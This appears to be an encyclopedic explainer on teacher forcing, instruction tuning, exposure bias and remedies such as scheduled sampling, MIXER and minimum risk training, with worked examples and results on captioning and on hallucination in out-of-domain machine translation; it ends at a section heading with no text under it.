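# Teacher forcing and instruction tuning: how each method trains language models and what it does to their behaviour

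## How models learn from reference outputs and instructions

Teacher forcing and instruction tuning are methods for training language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In teacher forcing, a model learns to predict each next piece of an existing text, and its input is always the correct earlier pieces rather than its own predictions. In instruction tuning, developers take a model that can already predict text and train it further on many instructions paired with good answers, so that it will follow new instructions. Teacher forcing got its name in 1989, and instruction tuning was developed in the early 2020s.

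Both methods train models on inputs that differ from those they receive in use. A model trained by teacher forcing learns to continue prefixes written by people, but in use it has to continue its own output, and researchers disagree about how much harm this does. An instruction-tuned model is trained on some instructions and later given others, and only experiments can show how much the training helps it follow the new ones.

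### Tokens and architectures

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The paper's vocabulary for English and German together had about 37,000 tokens. Muse Glimmer, an open model that Meta's researchers describe in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), has a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens.

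At each step the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The chain rule of probability turns these single predictions into a probability for a whole text:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the input (such as a German sentence to translate), $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the output tokens, and the tokens before $y_t$ are its prefix. The rule holds for any distribution, so predicting one token at a time loses nothing in principle. To generate text, a program picks either the most probable first token or one drawn at random according to the network's probabilities, appends it to the prefix, and runs the network again. This process, in which each token the model produces becomes part of its next input, is called free running.

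Much of the research on translation uses encoder–decoder models. The encoder turns the input into a series of vectors, and the decoder produces the output one token at a time, drawing on those vectors at every step. A decoder-only model has no separate encoder for text, so the input and output form a single sequence and $x$ is the first part of the prefix. Muse Glimmer handles text this way, although it has an added encoder for images.

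The encoder and the decoder also differ in which positions each position can use. A Transformer moves information between positions by attention. Each position computes a score for the others, converts the scores into weights and takes a weighted average. In an encoder, that average can include any position. In a decoder, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains, it includes only the position itself and earlier ones, because a mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Vaswani and colleagues also shifted the decoder's input by one place, so that the prediction at position $i$ depends only on tokens before $i$. Without the mask and the shift, a model could copy each answer from its input during training.

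### The teacher-forcing loss

Training needs a number to make smaller, the loss. Write $y^*$ for the reference output, the correct or human-written answer that the training data supplies, and $\theta$ for the network's adjustable weights. The teacher-forcing loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x,\,y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{t-1}\right)$$

Each term is zero when the model gives the reference token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. By the chain rule, the sum equals minus the logarithm of the probability of the complete reference output. Minimising the sum therefore maximises the probability that the model gives to that output.

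Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, and *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) treats "teacher forcing" as the recurrent-network literature's name for it. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains the principle with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20. That result is most probable if the coin's chance of heads is 0.85, so 0.85 is the estimate. Hanada adds that most people find this choice of estimate natural, but no theorem requires it.

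In an invented example of the arithmetic, the input is the German sentence "Wir haben ihn gefunden" and the reference translation is "We found him". Each word is one token, and the example omits the end-of-text marker.

| Input prefix | Reference token | Probability from the model | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | We | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| We | found | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| We found | him | 0.9 | 0.11 |
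| | | Product: 0.36 | Sum: 1.02 |

(A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms.) The prefix in the second row is "We", even though the model assigned half of its probability to other first words. The prefix would still be "We" if the model had assigned the highest probability to a different word.

At each position, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's raw score for a token is that token's probability, minus 1 if it is the reference token. At the first position, the derivative for "We" is −0.5, so the update raises that score and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. If the model already gives "him" a probability of 0.9 at the third position, the derivative is only −0.1, so the update changes the scores there much less.

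### Where the method came from and why it lasted

Williams and Zipser (1989) named teacher forcing in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and carries an internal state forward, and in their networks the outputs could also feed back into later steps. Their paper is mainly about a way to adjust the weights while the network runs, which requires a great deal of computation, and it presents teacher forcing as an addition to this method. In the passage quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*, they replace a unit's own output with the correct value, the "teacher signal", before the network computes its next steps. They say the technique was already in frequent use, so the practice is older than the name. Early users reported much shorter training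 times, although some with more hidden units in their networks ran into difficulties.

Teacher forcing has lasted partly because it keeps gradients, the derivatives used to adjust each weight, under control. In a recurrent network, the output at step 50 depends on all 49 steps before it, so its gradient includes a long product of derivatives across those steps. If a small change at one step becomes a larger change at the next, the product explodes. Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, describe a severe form of this problem in chaotic systems, where nearby trajectories separate exponentially and the gradients explode with them. Feeding in reference values keeps the run close to the correct sequence and stops an early wrong output from disturbing everything after it.

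The other reason for using teacher forcing is that it lets a Transformer process all positions in a training example in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that a recurrent network must compute its states in order, which rules this out. Attention doesn't have this constraint, but parallel training also requires every input to be available before the computation starts. Teacher forcing meets this requirement because the inputs come from the reference. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the tokens at all output positions are known during training but are generated one at a time during prediction.

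Teacher forcing is much faster than having the model generate text during training. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pretrained the six open models of *K2-Horizon* (2026) on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. One pass over such a sequence yields around 8,000 predictions, each with its own loss. Generating a text of that length would take around 8,000 passes, one after another. The largest of the six models trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in this phase, which would have been hard to do without parallel computation. Lamb and colleagues added a free-running phase and a second network to the training of recurrent models, and found that training took three times as long as with teacher forcing alone.

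### Free running and exposure bias

Suppose that in the invented example the model gives "Do" a probability of 0.1 as the first word. This has little effect during training, because the update lowers the score of "Do" somewhat and the next prefix is "We" regardless. In free running with random draws, about one translation in ten begins with "Do", and the model must then assign probabilities to the next word after a prefix that the loss never covered for this German sentence. The model may have learned from other training sentences how English continues after "Do" (for instance, "Do not"), so it may produce good English unrelated to finding anyone.

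Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced the term exposure bias for the mismatch between training a model on reference prefixes and having it continue from its own. They expected the mistakes to "quickly accumulate" as a text goes on. Exposure bias describes how a model is trained and used, so it is present in any model trained only by teacher forcing. Error accumulation is a possible result, in which total error grows with output length faster than it would at a constant error rate per token. Whether exposure bias leads to error accumulation, and in which models, has to be measured.

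The harm could be small. If a model matched the distribution of its training data perfectly, prefixes sampled from it would have the same distribution as the reference prefixes, and there would be no mismatch. The mismatch matters only to the extent that the model is wrong, and better models are wrong less often. Also, not every departure from the reference is a mistake. The model in the example reproduces "We found him" in 36% of random runs, and some of the other 64% will be acceptable sentences like "We have found him".

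Bad output in free running can also have causes other than exposure bias. One, named by Ranzato and colleagues, is that the loss counts single words, whereas researchers judge a translation as a whole. They often use BLEU, which measures how much the translation's word sequences overlap with those of a reference. Another cause is search error, which can occur even in a network with no exposure bias. Choosing the most probable token at every step may not produce the most probable sentence, because a slightly less probable first word can lead to a much more probable continuation.

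Lamb and colleagues found the mismatch in the internal states of a recurrent model trained on vocal sounds. By step 500 of free running, when the model generates from its own outputs, its states were clearly separate from those under teacher forcing. Their method brought the two sets of states closer together, but the gains on text were modest. Prediction loss fell from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character when the model predicted single characters, and did not differ from teacher forcing when it predicted whole words. Those scores come from predictions on reference prefixes, so they are weak evidence of how well either network continues its own text. The first well-known attempts to train a model on its own words, in image captioning, had a different problem.

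### Instruction tuning

A base model, which is trained only to predict text, continues whatever text it receives. Given "Translate into English: Wir haben ihn gefunden", it may produce a translation, or it may produce more German sentences to translate, since exercise sheets often list several in a row.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual remedy. It trains an existing model further on example inputs and outputs, using teacher forcing and the same loss. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports that both SFT stages of the model A.X K1 minimise the standard negative log-likelihood, which is the sum given above. SFT can serve a single narrow purpose, such as summarising medical notes. Instruction tuning is SFT on many different instructions with their answers, and it aims to improve performance on instructions outside the training set. Researchers test for this with held-out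 tasks, which they keep out of training.

SFT data now covers a very wide range of tasks. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used examples of mathematics, coding, science, tool use, software engineering, conversation, creative writing, role-playing and safety, with instruction following as a separate category. The model performed best after about one and a half passes through the data. Meta's team trained Muse Glimmer for roughly one pass and prioritized quality and coverage over repetition, partly to keep the model's outputs varied.

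Developers usually make one adjustment to the loss: they count it on the answer tokens only. Cui, Li and Li (2026), in *A Brief Overview*, write the standard SFT loss in this form, with a sum that runs over the answer while the instruction appears only as a condition. For a decoder-only model, where instruction and answer form one sequence $s$, the same thing looks like this:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1}),\qquad m_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_t \text{ belongs to the answer}\\ 0 & \text{if } s_t \text{ belongs to the instruction}\end{cases}$$

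If the instruction is "Translate into English: Wir haben ihn gefunden" and the answer is "We found him", with the same three probabilities as before, the loss is again 1.02 nats. An instruction ten times as long would give the same loss if those probabilities didn't change, because the loss is computed only on the answer and doesn't train the model to predict what a user would type. The instruction still shapes the result, because every answer position attends to it and the gradient passes back through that computation.

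Teacher forcing is a way to compute a training signal. Instruction tuning is a choice of training data, and it normally uses that signal. Either can occur without the other. Developers used teacher forcing on translation pairs and plain text for years before anyone tuned on instructions. They can also improve instruction following without reference answers, as the K2 Team did in part of its largest model's training.

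### The place of both in current training

Muse Glimmer's training followed an order typical of 2026. It began with pretraining on a very large collection of text, code and images, then moved to mid-training on more selective data and longer sequences, and ended with SFT, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no reference output. The model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. In GRPO, an RL algorithm that Cui and colleagues describe, the model produces a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's weight in the update is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With four answers, one right (score 1) and three wrong (score 0), the right one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer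 gets that answer's weight, so a good step in a failed answer is penalized as much as the step that caused the failure. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, the weights are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

RL is on-policy, meaning that it trains on text from the current model, while ordinary SFT is off-policy because its text comes from another source. RL thus avoids exposure bias, but it works poorly on an untrained model. Ranzato and colleagues used vocabularies of 10,000 words or more, which allow at least $10^{40}$ possible ten-word sequences. A network that starts by choosing words at random will almost never produce one that earns a reward. Training with teacher forcing first makes the model good enough that some of its own attempts do.

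Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs or probabilities of another, the teacher. (In teacher forcing, "teacher" refers to the reference instead.) Meta pretrained Muse Glimmer this way, storing the 256 highest scores from a larger model, Muse Spark, at each position. The student learned to match these scores for the first 95% of pretraining and learned from the actual next tokens for the last 5%. The prefixes came from existing text throughout, so this was still teacher forcing, but with a more informative target for most of training. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, so the prefixes are its own, and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each token.

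The order of these stages is not fixed. For its largest model, the K2 Team ran RL first, training five separate copies for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. The team merged the copies by combining their weights, identified the merged model's remaining weaknesses, and trained it on demonstrations to correct them. This final SFT took 8.6 of the 13.3 days of post-training, compared with 4.7 for RL, but the copies trained in parallel, so days are a poor measure of the compute used. For its smallest model, the team replaced SFT with on-policy distillation. Two of the other small models tended to fall into repetitive loops, which the team attributed to extensive training on long tasks. To stop the loops, it added a short final stage after SFT, with training examples drawn from the models' own looping output.

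## Image captioning: mixing in the model's own words

An image-captioning model writes a sentence describing a photograph. In 2015 most of these models were recurrent networks trained by teacher forcing on human-written captions. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues proposed replacing some of the reference words in the training prefixes with the model's own words in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). Their method, scheduled sampling, became the first widely used remedy for exposure bias.

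### How scheduled sampling works

At every position, the training program flips a weighted coin. With probability $\epsilon$ it adds the reference token to the prefix, as in teacher forcing. Otherwise it adds a token from the model, either a random draw or the most probable one. The loss becomes

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x,\,\tilde y_1,\dots,\tilde y_{t-1}\right),\qquad \tilde y_s=\begin{cases}y^*_s & \text{with probability } \epsilon\\ \hat y_s & \text{with probability } 1-\epsilon\end{cases}$$

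where $\hat y_s$ is the model's own token. Only the prefix changes, and the target is still the reference token. In the "We found him" example, if the model draws "Do" as its first word, its next task is to predict "found" after "Do". The program treats the drawn token as a fixed input and passes no gradient back through the draw.

An untrained model produces nearly random words, so $\epsilon$ starts close to 1 and falls during training. Bengio and colleagues suggested three schedules, in which $i$ counts the batches of examples so far:

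- linear decay, $\epsilon_i=\max(\epsilon_{\min},\,k-ci)$, with a constant slope $c$ and a floor $\epsilon_{\min}$
- exponential decay, $\epsilon_i=k^i$ with $k<1$
- inverse sigmoid decay, $\epsilon_i=k/(k+e^{i/k})$ with $k\ge 1$

With $k=100$, the inverse sigmoid stays above 0.9 for about 240 batches, passes 0.5 near batch 460 and drops below 0.1 near batch 680. An exponential schedule with $k=0.99$ reaches 0.5 by batch 69. The method also needs a separate coin flip for each word. When the researchers flipped once per caption, the scores were as poor as with no reference words, probably because consecutive errors reinforced one another early in training.

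### Results on captions, parse trees and speech

For captioning, Bengio and colleagues used MSCOCO, a Microsoft collection of photographs with five human captions each. They trained a recurrent network on 75,000 images and tested it on 5,000 others, using an inverse sigmoid schedule in training and a vocabulary of 8,857 words. All three metrics below measure overlap with the human captions, and CIDEr gives more weight to rare, informative phrases.

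| Words in the training prefix | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only (teacher forcing) | 28.8 | 24.2 | 89.5 |
| Reference and model (scheduled sampling) | 30.6 | 24.3 | 92.1 |
| Reference and random vocabulary words | 29.2 | 24.2 | 90.9 |
| Model only | 11.2 | 15.7 | 49.7 |

Scheduled sampling improved BLEU-4 and CIDEr scores but barely changed METEOR. Putting random words in the prefixes, instead of the model's own, produced over half of the CIDEr gain and about a fifth of the BLEU-4 gain. Some of the benefit therefore came from the noise, which can reduce overfitting, rather than from practice with the model's own mistakes.

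The same doubt applies to parsing, where the network converts a sentence into its grammatical tree. Scheduled sampling raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 86.54 to 88.08. But with only 40,000 training examples, the researchers could not tell whether it helped by reducing overfitting or by reducing the mismatch between training and use.

Speech recognition gave much clearer evidence of a mismatch. The network had to label each frame, a short slice of a recording, with one of 180 sound classes. The teacher-forced network got 15.0% of frames wrong when given the correct previous labels and 46.0% wrong in free running. When $\epsilon$ fell from 0.25 to 0 during training, the two error rates were 34.3% and 34.5%. The first figure in each pair comes from validation recordings and the second from test recordings, but this difference is unlikely to account for a gap of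 31 points. Neighbouring frames usually share a label, so Bengio and colleagues think the teacher-forced network relied on the previous label and learned too little from the sound.

### Why the method aims at the wrong distribution

Scheduled sampling changes the prefix but not the target, so the target may no longer fit the prefix. Ranzato and colleagues illustrate this with the reference sentence "I took a long walk". If the model has produced "I took a walk", the next target is still "walk", so the update makes the model more likely to continue with "I took a walk walk".

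Such cases don't average out over a large dataset, as Huszár (2015) proved in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*. A training method is consistent if a flexible enough model, given enough data, learns the true distribution. Huszár used two-word sequences to show that scheduled sampling, unlike teacher forcing, is not consistent.

Suppose the data contain "red apple" and "yellow banana" equally often, and the model correctly begins with each colour half of the time. The program now replaces the first word of each example with a draw from the model but keeps the second word as the target. The target "apple" may then follow "yellow", and the target "banana" may follow "red". A drawn "red" precedes "apple" half of the time and "banana" the other half, and the same is true of a drawn "yellow". The best prediction is therefore a probability of 0.5 for each fruit, whatever the first word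 is.

Huszár's general version uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that is zero only when they are identical. Let $P$ be the true distribution and $Q$ the model's. When the first word is a draw from the model, the training objective is, apart from a constant,

$$\mathrm{KL}\left[P(x_1)\,\|\,Q(x_1)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q(x_1)}\,\mathrm{KL}\left[P(x_2)\,\|\,Q(x_2\mid z)\right]$$

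Teacher forcing would compare the model's prediction after $z$ with $P(x_2\mid z)$, the true distribution of second words after $z$. This objective compares it with $P(x_2)$, the overall frequency of second words, because the model never sees the first word that belonged to the target. If the model has the first word's distribution right, the best prediction for a given $\epsilon$ is a mixture:

$$Q(x_2\mid z)=\epsilon\,P(x_2\mid z)+(1-\epsilon)\,P(x_2)$$

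At $\epsilon=0.5$, "banana" follows "red" with probability 0.25, and a quarter of all outputs are "red banana" or "yellow apple", compared with half at $\epsilon=0$. In longer sequences, the optimal model at $\epsilon=0$ predicts each word from its position alone, and Huszár pointed out that a recurrent network could do this by using its internal state as a counter. This fits the speech experiment, where Bengio and colleagues noticed that the network trained only on its own labels effectively ignored them. This did little harm because the recording contained most of the necessary information.

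The problem is smaller when the input largely determines the output. If a photograph shows only a red apple, all its two-word captions end in "apple", and mixing in the model's own words is harmless. The problem arises when one input has several correct outputs, such as the five captions of an MSCOCO image. Most sentences have a single correct parse tree, so the inconsistency matters less in parsing.

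Even so, a system trained with scheduled sampling won the 2015 MSCOCO captioning contest. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) reports that it came first on the automatic metrics and tied for first with a Microsoft Research team in the human evaluation. Huszár speculated that the developers had stopped training before the model converged, and that a lucky combination of stopping point, random restarts, network structure and schedule could then have produced an improvement. The speech experiment offers some support for this, because the networks trained on their own labels peaked after about 9 passes through the data and then got worse, while the teacher-forced ones peaked after about 14. Bengio and colleagues instead attributed this to the missing gradient through the draws.

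The win is weak evidence for scheduled sampling, since the entry included several other improvements. On the 5,000 test images, combining ten teacher-forced networks raised BLEU-4 from 28.8 to 30.7, slightly more than scheduled sampling did for one network.

### Rewards and discriminators

Ranzato and colleagues dropped the word-by-word target and used reinforcement learning, with a reward $r$ that measures how well the whole output $\hat y$ matches the reference. The loss is minus the expected reward:

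$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p_\theta}\left[r(\hat y)\right]$$

The reward was BLEU for translation and captioning. For summarisation it was ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's two-word sequences that appear in the output. To minimise this loss they used REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. Its derivative with respect to the raw score of a token $v$ at step $t$ is

$$\left(r-\bar r_t\right)\left(p_\theta(v)-\mathbf{1}[v=\hat y_t]\right)$$

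where $\bar r_t$ is an estimate of the reward to expect at that step. The second bracket is the teacher-forcing derivative, with the model's chosen token in place of the reference token. Suppose the model chooses a word to which it gave a probability of 0.1. If the output earns 0.2 more than expected, the derivative is −0.18 and the word's score rises. If it earns 0.2 less, the derivative is +0.18 and the score falls.

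REINFORCE alone never converged in a reasonable time, so the full method, MIXER, begins with teacher forcing. It then applies REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each output and keeps teacher forcing for the rest. MIXER then extends REINFORCE backwards by two or three words at a time until it covers the whole output. The scores below are for recurrent networks that choose the most probable word at every step.

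| Task (metric) | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Captioning (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

In translation, scheduled sampling alone achieved 2.4 of MIXER's 3.0-point gain, so practice on the model's own prefixes may explain most of the improvement. In summarisation, scheduled sampling made the model worse, so MIXER's gain must have come from something else. Part of it came from training MIXER on the same metric that the researchers used for testing. A summarisation model trained to raise ROUGE-2 scored only 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of teacher forcing. But the shared metric doesn't explain the whole gain, because a model trained to raise BLEU still reached 15.1 on ROUGE-2.

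Captioning researchers later built on this approach with self-critical training, in which the estimate $\bar r_t$ is the reward of the caption the model produces when it always picks the most probable word. *COMO* (2026), a paper on recognising drawings of molecules, credits this method with large improvements over teacher-forced captioning models.

Professor forcing, a method from Lamb and colleagues, keeps the teacher-forcing loss and adds a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator uses the model's internal states and outputs to classify whether the model is continuing reference prefixes (teacher forcing) or its own (free running). A term added to the model's loss falls when the discriminator classifies free running as teacher forcing. In one experiment, the researchers trained a handwriting model on sequences of 50 pen movements, enough for a few letters, and had it generate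 1,000 movements. Volunteers preferred the professor-forcing samples in 77% of 768 comparisons with teacher forcing. But the two methods performed equally well on speech sequences shorter than 100 steps. Word-level text showed no gain either, so the method offered little benefit for captions or translations of ordinary length.

### The cost for Transformers

Teacher forcing remained the normal choice. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) noted in *Neural Text Generation* that most of the best text generators still used it because it converged faster and trained more reliably than the alternatives. The move to Transformers strengthened the case for teacher forcing.

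Bengio and colleagues saw no meaningful slowdown from scheduled sampling in their recurrent networks. But it prevents parallel training in a Transformer, because some of the inputs are words the model has yet to generate. In *Parallel Scheduled Sampling*, Duckworth, Neelakantan and colleagues (2019) measured the slowdown on a dialogue model with about a million parameters. Teacher forcing ran at 47 training steps per second and scheduled sampling at 0.13, roughly 360 times slower. They considered scheduled sampling infeasible for their larger models.

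Mihaylova and Martins (2019), in *Scheduled Sampling for Transformers*, avoided this by running the decoder twice. The first pass predicts every position at once from reference prefixes. The program mixes these predictions with the reference tokens, and the second pass computes the loss on the mixed prefixes. This only approximates free running, because each prediction follows a correct prefix and two neighbouring predictions may not fit together. Duckworth and colleagues proved that, for an output of $T$ tokens, $T$ passes with no reference tokens in the mix give exactly the distribution of free running. They mostly used one extra pass, which ran at 35 steps per second.

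The gains were small, though speed was no longer the obstacle. Dou and Gales ran similar comparisons in *Parallel Attention Forcing for Machine Translation* (2022), as did Liu, Meng and colleagues in *Confidence-Aware Scheduled Sampling for Neural Machine Translation* (2021). The BLEU scores below are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Teacher forcing | Parallel scheduled sampling |
|---|---|---|
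| Mihaylova and Martins, German to English | 29.62 | 29.58 |
| Mihaylova and Martins, Japanese to English | 19.46 | 20.87 |
| Duckworth and colleagues, English to German | 28.74 | 28.57 |
| Dou and Gales, English to German | 28.68 | 28.19 |
| Liu and colleagues, English to German, large model | 28.90 | 29.62 |

The figures for Mihaylova and Martins come from their best variant on Japanese, which feeds the second pass a weighted blend of word vectors. When they fed it the single most probable word instead, the scores fell to 20.57 and 15.13.

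One reason for the small gains is that a well-trained model usually predicts the reference token. Liu and colleagues found that it did so for about 70% of the tokens in their English–German training data, so most replacements changed nothing. Their version keeps the reference token where the model's confidence is 0.9 or lower and uses the model's prediction between 0.9 and 0.95. Above 0.95, it inserts a random word from the same sentence. This raised the large model's score to 30.09. They also tried the reward-based methods on a smaller Transformer. MIXER added 0.64 BLEU, and minimum risk training, which lowers the expected error over a sample of the model's own translations, added 0.65. MIXER had added 3.0 to the score of Ranzato and colleagues' recurrent network, but with different data and a different search procedure.

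Duckworth and colleagues suspected that translations are too short to benefit from scheduled sampling, and their results on other tasks partly support this. In image generation, a standard measure of distance from real images fell from 52.39 to 41.47. But with their larger summarisation model, which wrote outputs of up to 1,500 tokens, scheduled sampling lowered the best ROUGE-2 score from 30.98 to 30.35. For dialogue, the abstract reports a gain of 1.6 BLEU, but the mean scores in the paper rise only from 14.11 to 14.73 at best.

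Scheduled sampling is still used where the outputs are continuous quantities. *SMORE* (2026) applies it to models of physical systems that change over time, and *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) applies it to a fast simulator of nuclear accidents. Dou and Gales explain that deviations cause fewer problems in such tasks because the reference's next value is still a sensible target after a small deviation in a continuous value, whereas the reference's next word may not be after one wrong word. Exposure bias seems to affect sound more than text, even when a model represents sound as tokens. In *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025), quality dropped considerably when a model that cleans up noisy speech had to continue from its own tokens, while the earlier text experiments it cites found little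 effect.

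## Machine translation: invented output on unfamiliar text

Translation researchers call text from one kind of source, such as laws or film subtitles, a domain. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained German–English recurrent networks on one domain each and tested them on the others. The network trained on software text translated "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you") as "Switches to paused". An older phrase-based system trained on medical text gave "Schaue by dich around", which at least shows the reader that something went wrong. The network's translation is a hallucination, which means fluent output that is false or unrelated to the input.

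*On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) proposed that exposure bias partly causes invented output on unfamiliar text. A model that has seen only correct prefixes in training may learn to rely on them too heavily. After a wrong first word, it would continue its own mistake instead of translating the source sentence. Ordinary test sets come from the same domain as the training data, so they might not reveal the problem.

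### Counting the hallucinations

Wang and Sennrich trained German–English Transformers on medical text and tested them on other medical text, law, IT, the Koran and subtitles. Two native German speakers rated translations for fluency and adequacy (how well the content matches the source). A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but inadequate. The raters gave the same adequacy rating to 82% of the translations they both rated.

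Hallucinations made up 33–35% of the teacher-forced models' translations of out-of-domain text, compared with 1–2% for medical text. The model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden", the test sentence used in the earlier worked example, as "Do not pass it". It turned a line telling the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth into wording that resembles a medicine leaflet, "Do not drive or use machines".

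### Minimum risk training

To test their explanation, Wang and Sennrich trained the models further with minimum risk training (MRT), a relative of the reward-based methods used for captioning. For each source sentence $x$, the model draws a set $S(x)$ of candidate translations, four in this experiment. A penalty $\Delta$ measures how far each candidate is from the reference $y^*$. Here it is 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score. The loss for the sentence is the weighted average penalty:

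$$R(\theta)=\sum_{\tilde y\in S(x)}Q(\tilde y)\,\Delta(\tilde y,y^*),\qquad Q(\tilde y)=\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in S(x)}p_\theta(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much the model's own probabilities affect the weights. At the value used, 0.005, a candidate 100,000 times as probable as another gets only 6% more weight, so $R$ is close to a plain average.

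The derivative of $R$ with respect to a candidate's log-probability is $\alpha\,Q(\tilde y)\,(\Delta(\tilde y,y^*)-R)$. If four equally weighted candidates have penalties of 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, the average penalty $R$ is 0.7, so the update makes the first two more probable and the last two less probable. GRPO similarly compares answers with their group's average. MRT has no exposure bias because all the prefixes come from the model.

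The experiment included models with and without label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the reference token to the rest of the vocabulary. The percentages below come from 500 out-of-domain translations per model.

| Training | Medical BLEU | Out-of-domain BLEU | Out-of-domain hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 58.3 | 9.7 | 35% |
| Teacher forcing, then MRT | 58.4 | 10.2 | 29% |
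| Teacher forcing with label smoothing | 58.9 | 11.2 | 33% |
| The same, then MRT | 58.8 | 12.0 | 26% |

Both reductions in hallucinations are statistically significant, while the medical scores hardly changed. A German-to-Romansh model trained on legal text showed the same pattern. MRT raised its score on blogs from 18.0 to 18.7, while its score on legal text stayed at 53.9. On a third dataset, however, MRT raised the in-domain score by 0.5 BLEU.

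BLEU scores alone would not have shown the full effect. Label smoothing without MRT scored one BLEU point higher out of domain than MRT without label smoothing, but it produced slightly more hallucinations. MRT's output was still often bad. It translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" as "We have found it", but it translated the Koran line as "Do not apply to dleugner", where "dleugner" is a garbled form of the German word for deniers.

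### After a wrong first word

Wang and Sennrich then tested whether the models would penalise a hallucination once it had begun. They paired each out-of-domain source sentence with its reference translation and with a "distractor", a random sentence of the same length from the medical test set. At each position in the reference and the distractor, they fed the model the preceding words and recorded the probability it gave the next word.

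The teacher-forced model clearly preferred the reference only for the first few tokens. After that, it gave the distractor's tokens about the same probability as the correct ones, even though the distractor was unrelated to the source. MRT raised the probabilities of later tokens in both, but more in the references.

This comparison somewhat favours the distractors, because they are medical sentences and the model was trained on medical English. But later tokens showed a similar trend when the references were also medical. The results differed at the start, where the model gave the first tokens of a medical reference much higher probabilities than the first tokens of a distractor. This suggests that the model seldom begins a hallucination on familiar text, although it is just as poor at penalising one.

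### Why a wider search can make translations worse

Translation systems usually generate text by beam search. At each step, the program extends each of the $k$ most probable partial translations by one token and keeps the $k$ most probable results, where $k$ is the beam width. A wider beam finds more probable translations, but Koehn and Knowles found that quality falls beyond a certain width, which ranged from 4 to about 30 depending on the language pair.

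Training does not penalize the model for what it predicts after a wrong start, which may explain why a wider beam can produce a hallucination that a narrower one avoids. Suppose the model gives the three words of the correct translation, "We found him", probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, a product of 0.06. It gives the hallucination "Do not drive" 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, a product of 0.072. A beam of 1 drops "Do" at the first step and finds the correct translation. A beam of 2 keeps both first words and selects the hallucination, because the model assigns it the higher overall probability. The fault is in the model's probabilities, and the narrow beam avoids the hallucination only because it misses the more probable sentence.

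The out-of-domain results fit this account. Each cell gives BLEU, then the share of hallucinations.

| Training | Beam of 1 | Beam of 4 | Beam of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 8.9, 28% | 9.7, 35% | 9.3, 37% |
| Teacher forcing, then MRT | 9.1, 24% | 10.2, 29% | 9.9, 33% |
| Teacher forcing with label smoothing | 10.6, 27% | 11.2, 33% | 9.4, 39% |
| The same, then MRT | 11.3, 24% | 12.0, 26% | 10.9, 32% |

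Hallucinations increase with beam width in every row, even from 1 to 4, where BLEU also improves. With label smoothing, MRT's advantage in BLEU grows from 0.8 at a beam of 4 to 1.5 at a beam of 50. The hallucination figures for beams of 1 and 50 come from only 200 translations per model, so a gap like 39% versus 32% could be due to chance.

Koehn and Knowles gave a different main cause for the lower quality with wide beams, which is that the translations become too short. A sentence's probability is a product of numbers below 1, so short translations have an advantage, and a wide beam finds more of them. Adjusting the scores for length moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases, but quality still fell beyond that. Wang and Sennrich also adjusted for length and still saw lower quality at a width of 50, so hallucination seems to be an additional cause.

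### Doubts about error propagation

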